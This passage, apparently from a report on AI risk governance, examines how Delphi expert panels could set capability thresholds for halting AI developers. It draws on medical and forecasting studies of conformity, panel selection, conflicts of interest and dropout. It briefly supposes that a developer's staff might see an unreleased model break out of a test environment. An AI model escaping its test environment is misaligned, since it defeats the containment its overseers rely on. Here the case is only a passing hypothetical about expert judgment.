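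Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, argue that researchers should ask what makes people change their opinions for the better. In their forecasting experiment, people were more likely to change their minds in small and large groups than in medium-sized ones, but group size had no effect on how much they improved. A facilitator therefore can't infer that a panel is learning just because many opinions change between rounds.

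### What five panels of clinicians did

Barrios and colleagues studied how opinions changed in five working Delphi panels, one each for psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists and social workers. The panels asked which aspects of a person's functioning are relevant when clinicians assess or treat schizophrenia. The first round was answered by 777 clinicians, and the analysis covers the 628 who finished. Each judged whether 160 to 184 items were relevant. In the last round, they judged each item again after seeing their own earlier answer and the percentage of the panel that had called it relevant, but no arguments.

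The clinicians left 88.8% of the ratings unchanged, and half of them changed fewer than 8% of theirs. One reason is that many items already had broad support, so most clinicians were in the majority from the start. Being reminded of their own earlier answers may also have made them less likely to change.

The pull is easier to see in the ratings that disagreed with the majority. Among items that at least 75% of the panel had called relevant, the average clinician had disagreed on about 12% and then switched nearly half of those ratings to the majority's side. The average clinician switched only about 4% of the ratings that had agreed with the majority.

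Items that started with at least 75% support tended to gain support in the last round, while items that started lower tended to lose it. The odds of gaining support were 15.3 times as high for items that started at or above 75% (95% interval 10.2–23.0). Because 75% is also a common threshold for consensus, a facilitator would see items just above the threshold rise further above it and items just below it fall further below.

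The 75% figure may not hold for other panels, though. The facilitators had told the clinicians that the final list should be as short as possible while still covering the most relevant needs. A clinician who saw that only 60% of colleagues supported an item therefore had a reason other than conformity to drop it. Barrios and colleagues offer this explanation themselves. Their measure also makes the panels look more divided than they were, because it counts an item that falls from 30% to 20% as losing agreement, although more of the panel now agrees that it's irrelevant. And since every clinician received feedback, nobody knows how many would have changed their ratings without it.

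Suppose an AI panel votes on which abilities should force a developer to halt, and the facilitator asks for a short list. If the panelists responded as the clinicians did, an ability named by 80% of them would gain votes in the next round, and one named by 60% would lose votes. The final list would then omit dangers that most of the panel had at first wanted to include, making the threshold laxer. If the facilitator had instead told panelists that missing a danger is worse than listing one too many, the ability named by 60% might well have gained votes.

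### Whose answers the panelists see

A panel may contain distinct groups, and the facilitator decides whether they see each other's answers. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) tested whether this choice affects the result. They were developing three lists: outcomes to measure in trials of colorectal cancer surgery, outcomes to measure in trials of breast reconstruction, and facts that surgeons should tell patients before an operation for oesophageal cancer. Patients and health professionals rated every item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned each person to see either their own group's scores or both groups' scores, shown separately. An item stayed on a group's list if at least 70% of its members rated it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or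 lower.

People changed about as many ratings whether they saw only their own group's scores or the other group's as well, but the resulting lists differed. Depending on the list and the group, between 3% and 22% of the items were kept under one kind of feedback but not the other. One such item in the colorectal study was "passing blood", which patients rated 7 on average in the first round and professionals rated 5. Among patients who then saw only other patients' scores, 79% rated it essential, so it was kept. Among patients who also saw the professionals' lower scores, only 55% did, so it would have been dropped.

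This looks like patients deferring to doctors, but the opposite happened with another item in the same study. Professionals had rated "lymph node harvest" higher than patients had, yet only 56% of the patients who saw the professionals' scores called it essential, against 74% of the other patients. Chance probably accounts for some of this. Each set of patients had just over 40 members, and in a group that small a result near 70% can easily be off by seven points in either direction. The two sets differed by less than five points on about a third of the items that were kept under only one kind of feedback.

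A more consistent finding is that patients and professionals agreed more when they saw both groups' scores. Agreement on which items to keep was 74% instead of 65% for colorectal surgery, 94% instead of 82% for breast reconstruction, and 78% instead of 65% for oesophageal surgery.

MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2018), in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, didn't find this effect in a survey on prostate cancer. They added a third kind of feedback, a summary that pooled patients' and professionals' scores. Patients and professionals agreed on 92% of outcomes when they saw only their own group's scores, 90% when they saw both groups' scores separately, and 87% when they saw the pooled summary (the paper's abstract gives 84%). But they had agreed on 84% to 91% before any feedback, so there was little disagreement to resolve. Also, only about 15 professionals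 received each kind of feedback. The two results are compatible if feedback matters mainly when groups start far apart. Experts on AI risk start far apart, as the cybersecurity workshop showed, so the trials by Brookes and colleagues are the better guide to how feedback would affect them.

In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) collected 2,298 reasons participants gave for changing their scores in three cancer surveys, including part of the prostate one. The most common reason was having had time to reflect (23%), which doesn't require feedback. The second most common was trying to see the matter from someone else's position (21%). Two-thirds of those answers mentioned other participants' scores, or about 14% of all the reasons the researchers could classify. The true share may be higher, since people don't always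 know what influenced them and may not want to admit following the majority.

Experts who mention other people's scores when they change their own may be learning from them rather than conforming. A surgeon who rates an outcome higher after seeing that patients care about it has learned something, because what patients care about is part of the question. But an engineer who lowers a danger threshold after seeing a lower median has learned something only if the experts who gave lower thresholds know things the engineer doesn't.

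### Closer together, but not always closer to the truth

Suppose each of the ten invented experts moves halfway to the median of 55. The answers become 42.5, 47.5, 47.5, 52.5, 52.5, 57.5, 57.5, 62.5, 67.5 and 72.5. Agreement, the share of answers within 10 points of the median, rises from 40% to 70%. The consensus rule requires 75%, so the facilitator sends out another round. If everyone moves halfway again, all ten answers are within 10 points and the panel reports full consensus. The median is still 55 and none of the experts has offered a new fact or argument, but a regulator who bases the limit on the cautious end of the range would now choose a laxer one.

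Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, observed something similar when they put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The students estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy, with no reward for agreeing. Between estimates, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the last two, which served as the control.

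When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged and they became more confident, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range. To include it, an observer had to count about one more estimate on each side of the middle than in the control condition. A minister who consulted such a group of experts would see a narrow range and confident experts, but would have less reason to think the truth lay in the middle than if the experts hadn't seen each other's estimates.

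The choice of summary statistic also affected the result. In one question, the true number of assaults was 9,272. The median first estimate was 4,000, but a few wild guesses raised the mean to 135,051. Lorenz and colleagues showed students the mean. Most estimates were too low, and the researchers think the group's error fell slightly because the inflated mean pulled those estimates up. On a question where people tend to guess too high, it would have pulled them further from the truth. AI panels also have to choose between the mean and the median when they estimate quantities such as the number of attackers, for which a few very high answers are common.

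Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that individual students had become more accurate. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed, but argued that this could happen without the group gaining anything. He relied on an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's mean + variance of the estimates

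When experts converge, the variance of their answers falls, so their average squared error must fall too, even if the mean stays where it was. In the earlier example of ten experts, where the right answer is 40, the average squared error starts at 610, with 289 from the squared error of the mean (57) and 321 from the variance. After everyone moves halfway to the median, it is 336, a drop of almost half. But the mean has only moved from 57 to 56, and the two experts who had the right answer now say 47.5.

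Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed the Zurich data and concluded that social influence had helped. It also helped in their own experiment, where students' second estimates were better on 12 of the 16 questions after a chat and on none when they answered twice alone. But both findings are about the accuracy of individual estimates. When Gürçay and colleagues applied the Zurich team's measure to their own data, they reached virtually the same conclusions as that team. The two teams therefore disagree more about what to measure than about what happened. For a threshold, the group's error matters more than individual errors because a regulator uses the panel's combined answer.

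Gürçay and colleagues also found that, on every question, the groups' second answers were less accurate than their best members' first estimates. This is a harsh standard, since nobody knows in advance who the best member will be, and one guess out of ten may be close by luck. Still, the groups had better information than they used.

Becker and colleagues later explained why the experiments gave conflicting results. They distinguish between exchanging numbers, which limits any one person's influence, and open discussion, where one person can in principle sway everybody. They find that exchanging numbers has a fairly stable effect on accuracy, whereas discussion can improve it more or reduce it, depending on how many people's estimates are on the same side of the group's mean as the truth.

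Suppose that five experts expect 5, 10, 10, 15 and 100 groups to attempt an attack next year. The mean is 28. If the right answer is 20, four of the five experts are below the mean, as the right answer is, and the most persuasive expert will probably pull the group toward it. If the right answer is 50, only the expert who said 100 is above the mean, and the most persuasive expert will probably pull the group away from the right answer. The panel would then expect too few attackers and set the capability threshold too lax. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and likewise found that the effect of social influence depends on both the spread of the first estimates and how concentrated influence is.

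This is an argument for the classic written Delphi over a video workshop when the facilitator can't guess which way the panel is wrong. But a written Delphi doesn't correct a panel whose members mostly lean the same way. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that when members of a biased crowd see each other's estimates, they cluster more tightly around the wrong value and take this for agreement. The paper proposes using people's resistance to influence as a clue to what they know. That could work for factual questions with nothing at stake, but on an AI panel it would also treat interest-group representatives who never change their answers as well informed.

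### A minority with evidence it can't share

Some people on an AI panel may know things they can't tell the others. An employee of a developer may have seen an unreleased model do something alarming, or a government official may have read a classified test report. Such panelists are likely to be few, as they were in the 272-expert panel. No experiment described here gave a few panelists secret evidence, so what follows is inference.

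Suppose that the three invented experts who answered 30, 40 and 40 have seen such a report, which shows that the right threshold is 40. They can write that the test understates what the model can do, but they can't say how they know. The other seven treat this as one more opinion from the low end of the range. These seven move halfway to the median in each round, and by the second revision they are all within 10 points of it. If the three keep their answers, agreement stops at 70% and the panel fails its consensus rule, but the regulator at least knows that something is unresolved. If just one of the experts at 40 moves as the seven do, agreement reaches 80%. The panel then reports a consensus on 55, which is 15 points too lax.

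Feedback pulls the result away from the informed minority's estimate whether that estimate is high or low, so it can also make the threshold too strict. If the secret report showed that the model fails at a crucial step of an attack, the informed minority would favor a high threshold, and the majority would pull the result down.

The other panelists have reason to discount the minority. They can't distinguish an employee who says 90 because of unpublished results from one who says 90 because a strict limit would cost the company money. Both keep their answers, and neither gives a reason that others can check. Anonymity makes this harder, since panelists don't know which answers come from people with access to unpublished results.

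A facilitator could follow Brookes and colleagues and show the answers of panelists with access to the secret evidence separately, so the rest of the panel would know that the low answers came from people who had seen more. But if only two or three panelists have access, their median could reveal who they are or what the report found. Separate feedback also wouldn't solve the problem of insiders who have a stake in the result. Letting every panelist see the evidence under the same secrecy rules would be more reliable, though it would limit the panel to people who can get clearance.

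If neither is possible, the facilitator can still publish the answers from every round. Barrios and colleagues note that comparing rounds shows whether a panel agreed from the start or only after feedback. In the example, the regulator would see that three experts began at 40 or below, that two of them never changed their answers, and that the median was 55 before the experts saw each other's answers.

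## Who is chosen for the panel

The ten invented experts had a median answer of 55 before any of them saw another's answer, so the median depended on who was chosen. Suppose the facilitator had recruited two people who answer 30 instead of the two who answered 80 and 90. The answers would then be 30, 30, 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60 and 70, with a median of 45. The threshold would be ten points stricter, with the same question and no expert changing their mind.

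### How experts reach a panel

A panel's organisers first have to decide what counts as expertise. idw, a German science news service, noted in an item on a review of selection methods that it is often unclear which criteria researchers use to pick their experts. Even clear criteria can favour some experts over others. For a German panel on arthritis care, Bock, Bammert and colleagues (2025), in *Development of routine-data-compatible quality indicators for the management of osteoarthritis*, required clinicians to have at least 15 years of experience. That makes sense in orthopaedics, but the same rule on an AI panel would exclude most people whose careers began with large language models. A rule based on publications, one of the ways to qualify for the 272-expert panel, works against company staff and officials who can't publish what they know.

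The facilitator then needs people to invite. In the Delphi study *Core principles of evolutionary medicine*, the researchers asked six recognised experts to nominate others. Five replied, and their 35 nominations covered 24 people. The researchers also included the original six and 32 people who had published in the field or taken part in its society's conferences. They wanted a diverse panel and asked for both generalists and specialists, but someone unknown to those five experts and inactive in that society had little chance of an invitation. A facilitator choosing a panel on AI dangers who began with six people from safety organisations would probably end up with a different list from one who began with six people from AI companies.

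Most people invited to join a panel don't take part. Bock and colleagues sent 239 emails through their professional networks and ended up with ten panelists. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, report similar difficulty in England, where the researchers invited random samples of general practitioners (GPs) and mental health specialists to judge three kinds of psychotherapy, and antidepressants, as treatments for chronic fatigue, back pain and irritable bowel syndrome. In the panels that worked by post, 16.8% of the invited specialists took part, compared with 7.2% of the GPs, so people close to the subject were more than twice as likely to join. Other panels met in person and took the first 14 people to reply, which probably favoured those with spare time or strong views.

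Panelists may also choose which questions to answer. The 272 experts did, so each AI risk had its own group of volunteers. People often study a danger because they think it is serious, so the estimates may overstate the risks, some more than others, which would also affect their ranking.

Some questions never reach the panel. In the arthritis study, two doctors who weren't panelists removed five of the 24 proposed quality measures before the first round, mainly because insurers' data couldn't capture them. The panelists later proposed six more. If an AI panel can't add to the facilitator's list of dangerous abilities, it can't correct omissions.

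### What a confidence interval leaves out

The usual formula for a confidence interval treats the panelists as a random sample of all the relevant experts. For ten people, the 95% interval is:

mean ± 2.26 × (standard deviation of the answers ÷ √10)

The original ten experts' estimates have a mean of 57 and a standard deviation of about 19, which gives an interval from 43 to 71. After the two replacements, the mean is 46, the standard deviation is about 14, and the interval runs from 36 to 56. The second interval is narrower and excludes the first panel's mean. A reader who saw only the second report would think the estimate quite precise.

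A larger panel doesn't solve this. Suppose that half of all AI experts are worried and would set the threshold at 40, while the other half would set it at 70. The average for the whole field is 55. The facilitator invites 1,000 people, 500 from each half, and 20% of the worried experts accept but only 10% of the others. The panel has 100 worried members and 50 unworried ones, and its mean is:

(100 × 40 + 50 × 70) ÷ 150 = 50

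The 95% interval runs from about 48 to 52, so it excludes 55. If the facilitator invited 10,000 people and they responded at the same rates, the interval would be narrower but still centred on 50.

A facilitator who knew that the field was evenly split could give the unworried panelists twice the weight and get back to 55. But the facilitator would need a list of the whole field and some knowledge of what the people who declined think. The English researchers at least had a national database of 27,723 GPs to sample from. Nobody has a comparable register of people competent to judge the dangers of AI, and it isn't obvious who would belong on it. The intervals in the 272-expert study have the same limitation, because they don't account for experts who would never have volunteered.

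### Doctors who judge their own procedures

Medicine has the best evidence on how membership changes a panel's answer, because doctors who perform a procedure often serve on panels with doctors who don't. Much of this evidence comes from the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. A panel, typically of nine experts, rates a procedure from 1 to 9 for each of many kinds of patient, according to whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The experts rate alone, meet to discuss the group's ratings, and rate again in private. The meeting distinguishes the method from a strict Delphi, but both use repeated private ratings and feedback. The question the experts answer is similar to whether a developer may release a model with a given level of ability.

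Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, had 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries rate two treatments for narrowed heart arteries. The treatments were angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens the artery with a balloon, and bypass surgery, which surgeons perform. Depending on the patient's condition, the surgeons rated angioplasty 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists did, and bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. Each group rated its own treatment higher than the other group did, so the surgeons were not just more generous raters. The panel was small, but other panels show the same tendency.

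In one panel, nine doctors rated surgery for a swollen abdominal aorta, the body's main artery. *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness* reports that the three vascular surgeons gave an average rating of 5.1 for appropriateness and the other six doctors 4.5. For necessity, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. This split, which the panel's summary ratings didn't show, explains why the vascular surgeons' professional societies had issued recommendations that differed markedly from the panel's.

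*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that rated the appropriateness of spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel had only chiropractors, and the other had both chiropractors and medical doctors. The chiropractors-only panel was more likely to call manipulation appropriate, but both panels judged it inappropriate more often than appropriate.

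Campbell, Hann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings*, describe earlier observational studies in which mixed panels of physicians judged differently from single-specialty panels. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, reviewed 22 studies that compared people within panels and 30 that compared panels with each other. They concluded that practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. Apart from specialty, they found little general evidence that any characteristic of the participants mattered, and no clear pattern by country.

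Their review also found that people whose own work is subject to performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than other people are. A danger threshold is a criterion that AI companies would have to meet, so this is perhaps the closest medical parallel to a developer's employee who helps to set one.

None of this proves that money or professional loyalty is the cause. Surgeons may know from experience that an operation works better than outsiders think, or people who already believed in it may have chosen to learn it. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) offer a partial test. They asked 1,058 American doctors to rate coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. For uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated it higher than cardiologists who didn't, so specialist training alone can't explain the difference.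 Doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery also rated it higher for these cases, while doctors employed by health maintenance organisations (insurers that provide care for a fixed fee and so have a reason to limit costs) rated it lower. These results are consistent with incentives influencing the ratings, though doctors' views may also influence where they choose to work.

The English experiment shows how the choice of mailing list can affect the result. Some of its mental health specialists came from the membership database of an association of behavioural and cognitive psychotherapists. For patients with chronic fatigue, the specialists rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher than the GPs did, after statistical adjustment, while the GPs rated antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. One round of feedback left most of the original difference in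 place, because participants moved only about 0.3 points toward their group's median for every point that separated them from it.

A facilitator can't detect a one-sided panel from how much its members disagree. *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005), from the same research programme, measured how far ratings lay from the group's median in 16 groups, some of GPs only and some mixed. The make-up of the group had no significant effect on that distance. An AI panel drawn entirely from companies might show the same spread of answers as a mixed one, but centred on a different threshold.

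### Whether a second panel would agree

In *Setback distances for unconventional oil and gas development*, one of the few published Delphi studies on a safety threshold, a panel of health specialists considered how far wells should be from people. The researchers warn that another panel might reach a different consensus. They also write that the panel lacked scientists and practitioners from the petroleum industry, who would have strengthened it.

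Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, measured how much panels chosen in the same way differ. They asked specialist societies to nominate experts, then randomly drew three panels of nine for each of two procedures, with a fixed share of seats for each specialty. When judging whether an operation was inappropriate, pairs of panels agreed on 94% to 96% of scenarios for operations to restore blood flow to the heart, and on 88%, 74% and 70% for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb.

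These percentages make the method look more reproducible than it is, because panels can agree often by chance. Suppose two panels each call 5% of scenarios inappropriate, at random. Both will say "not inappropriate" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and "inappropriate" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree 90.5% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

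If the two panels agree on 95% of scenarios, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Shekelle and colleagues report kappas of 0.52 for inappropriate heart operations and 0.51 for inappropriate hysterectomies, but 0.83 for necessary heart operations.

They then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the operations. Depending on the panel, the share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100% (a doubling) and the share classed as necessary by 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but shouldn't by themselves direct an individual patient's care.

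An AI threshold is probably harder for a second panel to reproduce than ratings of clear cases. Two panels would easily agree that a model unable to write working code can't run a cyberattack, and many easy cases like this raise the agreement rate when panels rate a long list of items. But a threshold is a single number, and it has to be set in the range where experts are unsure. A government could measure how much thresholds vary between panels by running two or three in parallel and publishing all the results.

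Shekelle and colleagues drew all three panels for each procedure from the same list of nominees, so comparing the panels measures differences due to chance in the draw. If the nominating societies had favoured doctors who like to operate, all three panels would have leaned towards operating, and their agreement would not have revealed the bias. Parallel panels on AI would need separate lists, preferably from organisations that disagree with each other.

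### Specialists' optimism about technology

Unlike doctors judging existing procedures, an AI panel also has to judge what a technology will do. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) studied such forecasts in two large surveys of future technologies, the German Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998. Panelists rated their own knowledge, which Tichy found an acceptable way to select experts, but the higher they rated it, the more optimistic they were. Top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised, how new it was, and whether their country could lead in exploiting it.

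Tichy attributes the specialists' optimism to their involvement in their fields and to their underestimating how hard it is to get a technology working and into use. The effect on an AI threshold depends on what the specialists are optimistic about. A specialist who overestimates how well a model works outside the laboratory will think it more useful to attackers and will want a stricter threshold. One who overestimates how well safeguards work will accept a laxer one. In Tichy's surveys, the optimism was stronger for organisational innovations, and many AI safeguards are organisational, such as monitoring procedures and rules about who may use a model. So it is at least plausible that specialists overestimate safeguards, though the surveys didn't test this.

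Industry experts can be more or less optimistic than other experts. In an energy Delphi by the German research institute IZT (2013), energy companies rated political risks slightly lower than academics and think tanks did. But *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) found that industry experts expected higher costs than public-sector experts did, perhaps because people who have to build something know best what can go wrong.

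Few studies outside clinical panels compare groups of panelists. *The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes* reports virtually no studies of how different expert groups judge, but says the few that exist suggest that judgments vary by group. *Is diversity in Delphi panelist groups useful?* (Hussler, Muller and Rondé, 2011) examined a French forecasting exercise on nuclear energy. *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight* (Förster and von der Gracht, 2014) compared company insiders with outsiders and found several significant differences between their evaluations.

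### Which way AI experts would push a threshold

Developers' employees know the most about unreleased models, but a strict threshold could stop their employers from selling those models. The medical evidence suggests that these employees would lean toward a lax threshold. That evidence points fairly consistently in this direction, but it comes from doctors, and no study has measured the effect in AI experts.

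Employees' commercial interests also depend on which company they work for. If a threshold lies just above what the leading model can do, the leader may have to stop first while competitors catch up, so an employee of a company further behind might prefer a strict threshold. Employees' experience could also influence them more than their commercial interests. Someone who has watched an unreleased model break out of a test environment may want a stricter limit than any outsider.

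Safety researchers would probably push the thresholds in the opposite direction from developers. Many chose their field because AI worried them, and the most worried may be the readiest to spend hours on a questionnaire about it, as the 272-expert team acknowledged. The evidence for this is weaker than for developers, because the English response rates show that people close to a subject join more readily, but not that worried people do. Safety researchers can also have a professional stake, since their funding depends partly on how seriously donors and governments take the danger. Their worry isn't necessarily mistaken, and some of them may be worried because they have studied the models closely.

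Biologists and security specialists are harder to predict. They know how an attack works and where it usually fails, but may not have kept up with what the newest models can do. A virologist who knows how often laboratory work goes wrong might set a lax threshold. Another might know that attackers get stuck at one particular step, see that a model could help with it, and set a strict one. The specialists in the cybersecurity workshop came from the same broad field and still disagreed widely. A panelist's profession is therefore a poor guide to whether they will favor a strict or a lax threshold.

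The medical figures give a rough idea of the size of these effects. Differences of about 0.6 to 1.2 points, on a scale whose ends are 8 points apart, correspond to about 7 to 15 points on the invented test from 0 to 100. If developers' answers were 15 points higher than everyone else's, two developers on a panel of ten would raise its mean by 3 points, and five would raise it by 7.5. The replacements at the start of this section lowered the mean by 11 points because they swapped the two most permissive experts for two who were as strict as anyone on the panel. A facilitator who recruits in good faith would probably shift the mean by less than that, unless AI experts differ among themselves much more than doctors do, as the workshop suggests they might.

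The facilitator can find out who has a stake by asking all panelists about current and past employment, shares, consulting work and research funding before the first round. Past employment matters because former employees may still own shares. The final report can then give the number of panelists with each kind of interest without naming anyone. A stricter rule would bar panelists from judging whether their own employer's model has crossed a threshold, but still let them help set the threshold.

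### The case for experts and the limits of balance

Panels still need experts despite these biases, because estimating how much a model would help an attacker takes technical knowledge, even if trained forecasters may be better at turning that knowledge into probabilities. Small expert panels can also be more representative than their recruitment suggests. Ayanian and colleagues found that the median ratings from their large survey and from a panel of nine clinical experts were within one point of each other for 17 of 20 kinds of patient. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reviewed the methodological studies of the RAND/UCLA method in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* and reached the conclusion in its title. Shekelle, a co-author, had led the comparison of parallel panels.

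One point is a generous margin, though, because specialties often differ by about that much. The survey also shows only that the panel agreed with practising doctors, who could have been wrong too. A regulator could use a similar survey of AI researchers to check whether a panel was typical of the field, but not whether its threshold was safe.

The usual remedy for a one-sided panel is to include different kinds of experts. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels with several specialties because these can consider a wider range of opinions than panels with only one, and Tichy recommends experts with different levels of knowledge and different affiliations. Most facilitators already try to mix their panels. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* counts only 18 of 287 studies (6%) that reported a panel drawn from a single group of experts.

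Whoever selects the panel can determine the result by deciding how many places each group gets. Suppose every developer would answer 70 and every safety researcher 40. The median is 70 on a panel of six developers and four safety researchers, but 40 if the numbers are reversed. Reassigning two places therefore moves the threshold by 30 points, whereas the mean would move only from 58 to 52. An even split gives a median of 55, which nobody on the panel supports and which is right only if the two groups are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

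A wider range of views doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. In the English research programme, groups made up only of GPs agreed with the published evidence more often than mixed groups did. Affiliation is also only a rough guide to what someone believes or stands to gain. A university researcher may have a grant from an AI company, and a company may employ people whose job is to look for reasons to delay its models. If a facilitator fills the company places with such people, the panel's opinions may still be unbalanced even though its affiliations are balanced.

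Strict balance could also leave a panel less informed, because nearly everyone who has worked with unreleased models is employed by a developer. To avoid this, developers' staff could present test results and answer the panel's questions in writing, while people without a stake in the outcome make the estimates. The panel would still depend on what the companies chose to disclose, so it would need the right to ask for particular tests.

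Whatever the mix of panelists, the facilitator can record each one's affiliation and publish the answers by group, provided the groups are large enough to protect anonymity. Researchers found the split among the aorta specialists only because they could later separate the surgeons' ratings from the rest. In the example of the panel with equal numbers from each group, a regulator who saw 70 for developers and 40 for safety researchers would know to ask why they differ before writing 55 into a rule.

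## Who drops out between rounds

A carefully balanced panel can lose its balance before the last round because some panelists stop answering. Suppose the three strictest of the ten invented experts, who answered 30, 40 and 40, don't return for the second round, and the other seven repeat their first answers. The mean rises from 57 to 65.7 and the median from 55 to 60. Agreement within 10 points of the median rises from 40% to 71%. If the expert who answered 90 then leaves too, agreement reaches 83% and the panel meets its 75% consensus rule. The panel now appears to agree on a laxer threshold, although nobody has changed their mind.

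Researchers call this loss of panelists attrition. To see how it moves the mean, score each expert 1 for staying and 0 for leaving. Then:

mean of those who stay − mean of the full panel = covariance of staying with the answer ÷ share who stay

The covariance measures how much staying goes with giving a high answer. It equals the average of staying × answer, minus the share who stay × the full panel's mean. When the three strictest experts leave, the other seven answers add up to 460, so the average of staying × answer across all ten is 46. The share who stay is 0.7 and the full panel's mean is 57, so the covariance is 46 − 0.7 × 57 = 6.1. Dividing 6.1 by 0.7 gives the 8.7-point rise in the mean.

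Losing more experts can distort the threshold less. If the four experts who answered 40, 40, 70 and 80 leave, the mean only slips from 57 to 56.7 and the median stays at 55. The covariance is close to zero because strict and lax experts left in equal numbers. But agreement still rises from 40% to 67%, since all four were far from the median. A regulator would get the same threshold but overestimate what share of experts support it.

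### Why people leave

Panels seem to lose more members when questionnaires are long. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, analysed 31 Delphi surveys for core outcome sets, with 72 panels in total. In most of the surveys, at least 80% of the people invited to the second round of voting answered, but response rates ranged from 45% to 100%. The response rate was 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra items and 0.8 points lower for every ten extra panel members.

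These are associations from an exploratory analysis. Organisers of small panels had usually contacted people directly, while organisers of large panels relied more on public calls, so personal contact may explain part of the difference. The number of rounds had no significant effect, but Gargon and colleagues could only analyse the second round of voting. A facilitator therefore can't use their result to estimate how many people would drop out in a third or fourth round.

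The longest list in the response-rate data had 148 items. In the 272-expert AI study, a panelist who rated eight risks made about 300 entries. If response rates kept falling with length at the same rate, a list that long would have a response rate about 40 percentage points lower than a very short one, yet 79% of the panel finished. Letting panelists choose which risks to rate may have helped, since they could limit their workload.

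Dropout may depend on a survey's difficulty as well as its length. Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, randomly assigned 36 patients and clinicians to either rate or rank priorities for heart care. Participants found ranking harder, and five of the 18 assigned to it dropped out, compared with one of the 18 assigned to rating. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.177).

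The feedback itself may also drive people away. In *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016), more experts dropped out after receiving both statistics and reasons than after receiving reasons alone. Perhaps the longer feedback was more work, or perhaps experts who saw from the statistics that they were outnumbered decided there was no point in continuing. The second explanation would fit the lower agreement among experts who saw only reasons, but the dropout totals can't show which is right. If the second is right, part of the consensus reached after showing statistics comes from people who disagreed leaving the panel.

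People who drop out of Delphi panels usually say they lacked time. Niederberger and colleagues surveyed participants in a three-round Delphi on the terminology of children's language disorders. The 23 dropouts who replied found the study more time-consuming than did the 156 people who completed it. But only 40% of the experts replied, and those who had quit because the majority annoyed them were probably less likely to fill in another questionnaire. Williamson and colleagues add other causes, including holidays, long gaps between rounds and professionals leaving the health service.

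### Whether dissenters leave first

Many writers on the Delphi method worry that dissenters are the most likely to leave. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, wrote that people with minority opinions "may be more likely to drop out", which would exaggerate the consensus. Gargon and colleagues repeated this possibility. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* quotes them and adds that most of the studies it reviewed didn't discuss why people left.

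Researchers can test whether dissenters are more likely to drop out, because dropouts, unlike people who refuse the first invitation, have already given some answers. In the largest such test covered here, *Development of a standardised set of metrics for monitoring site performance* (Whitham, Turzanski and colleagues, 2018), people who run clinical trials were asked how to judge whether a participating hospital is performing well. Of the 277 who completed the first round, 211 (76%) completed all three. After each round, the researchers compared the scores of those who left with the scores of those who continued and found no evidence of bias. However, each round took about 15 minutes and everyone who finished entered a prize draw, so a frustrated dissenter had little reason to leave.

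Two smaller studies also found no clear difference between those who left and those who stayed. In *Multidisciplinary stakeholder-informed identification of key characteristics for implementation of workplace genetic testing*, which combined surveys with a workshop, 43 people began and 30 completed the final survey. The share who supported or would permit such testing was similar in both groups. In *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, 38 of 74 experts completed the second round, and their first-round ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the other 36. But the researchers used a very strict cut-off for significance (p < 0.001), which groups of that size would reach only if their averages differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. On the invented AI panel, where the standard deviation is 19, that is about 15 points, so a test this strict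 could miss a large bias.

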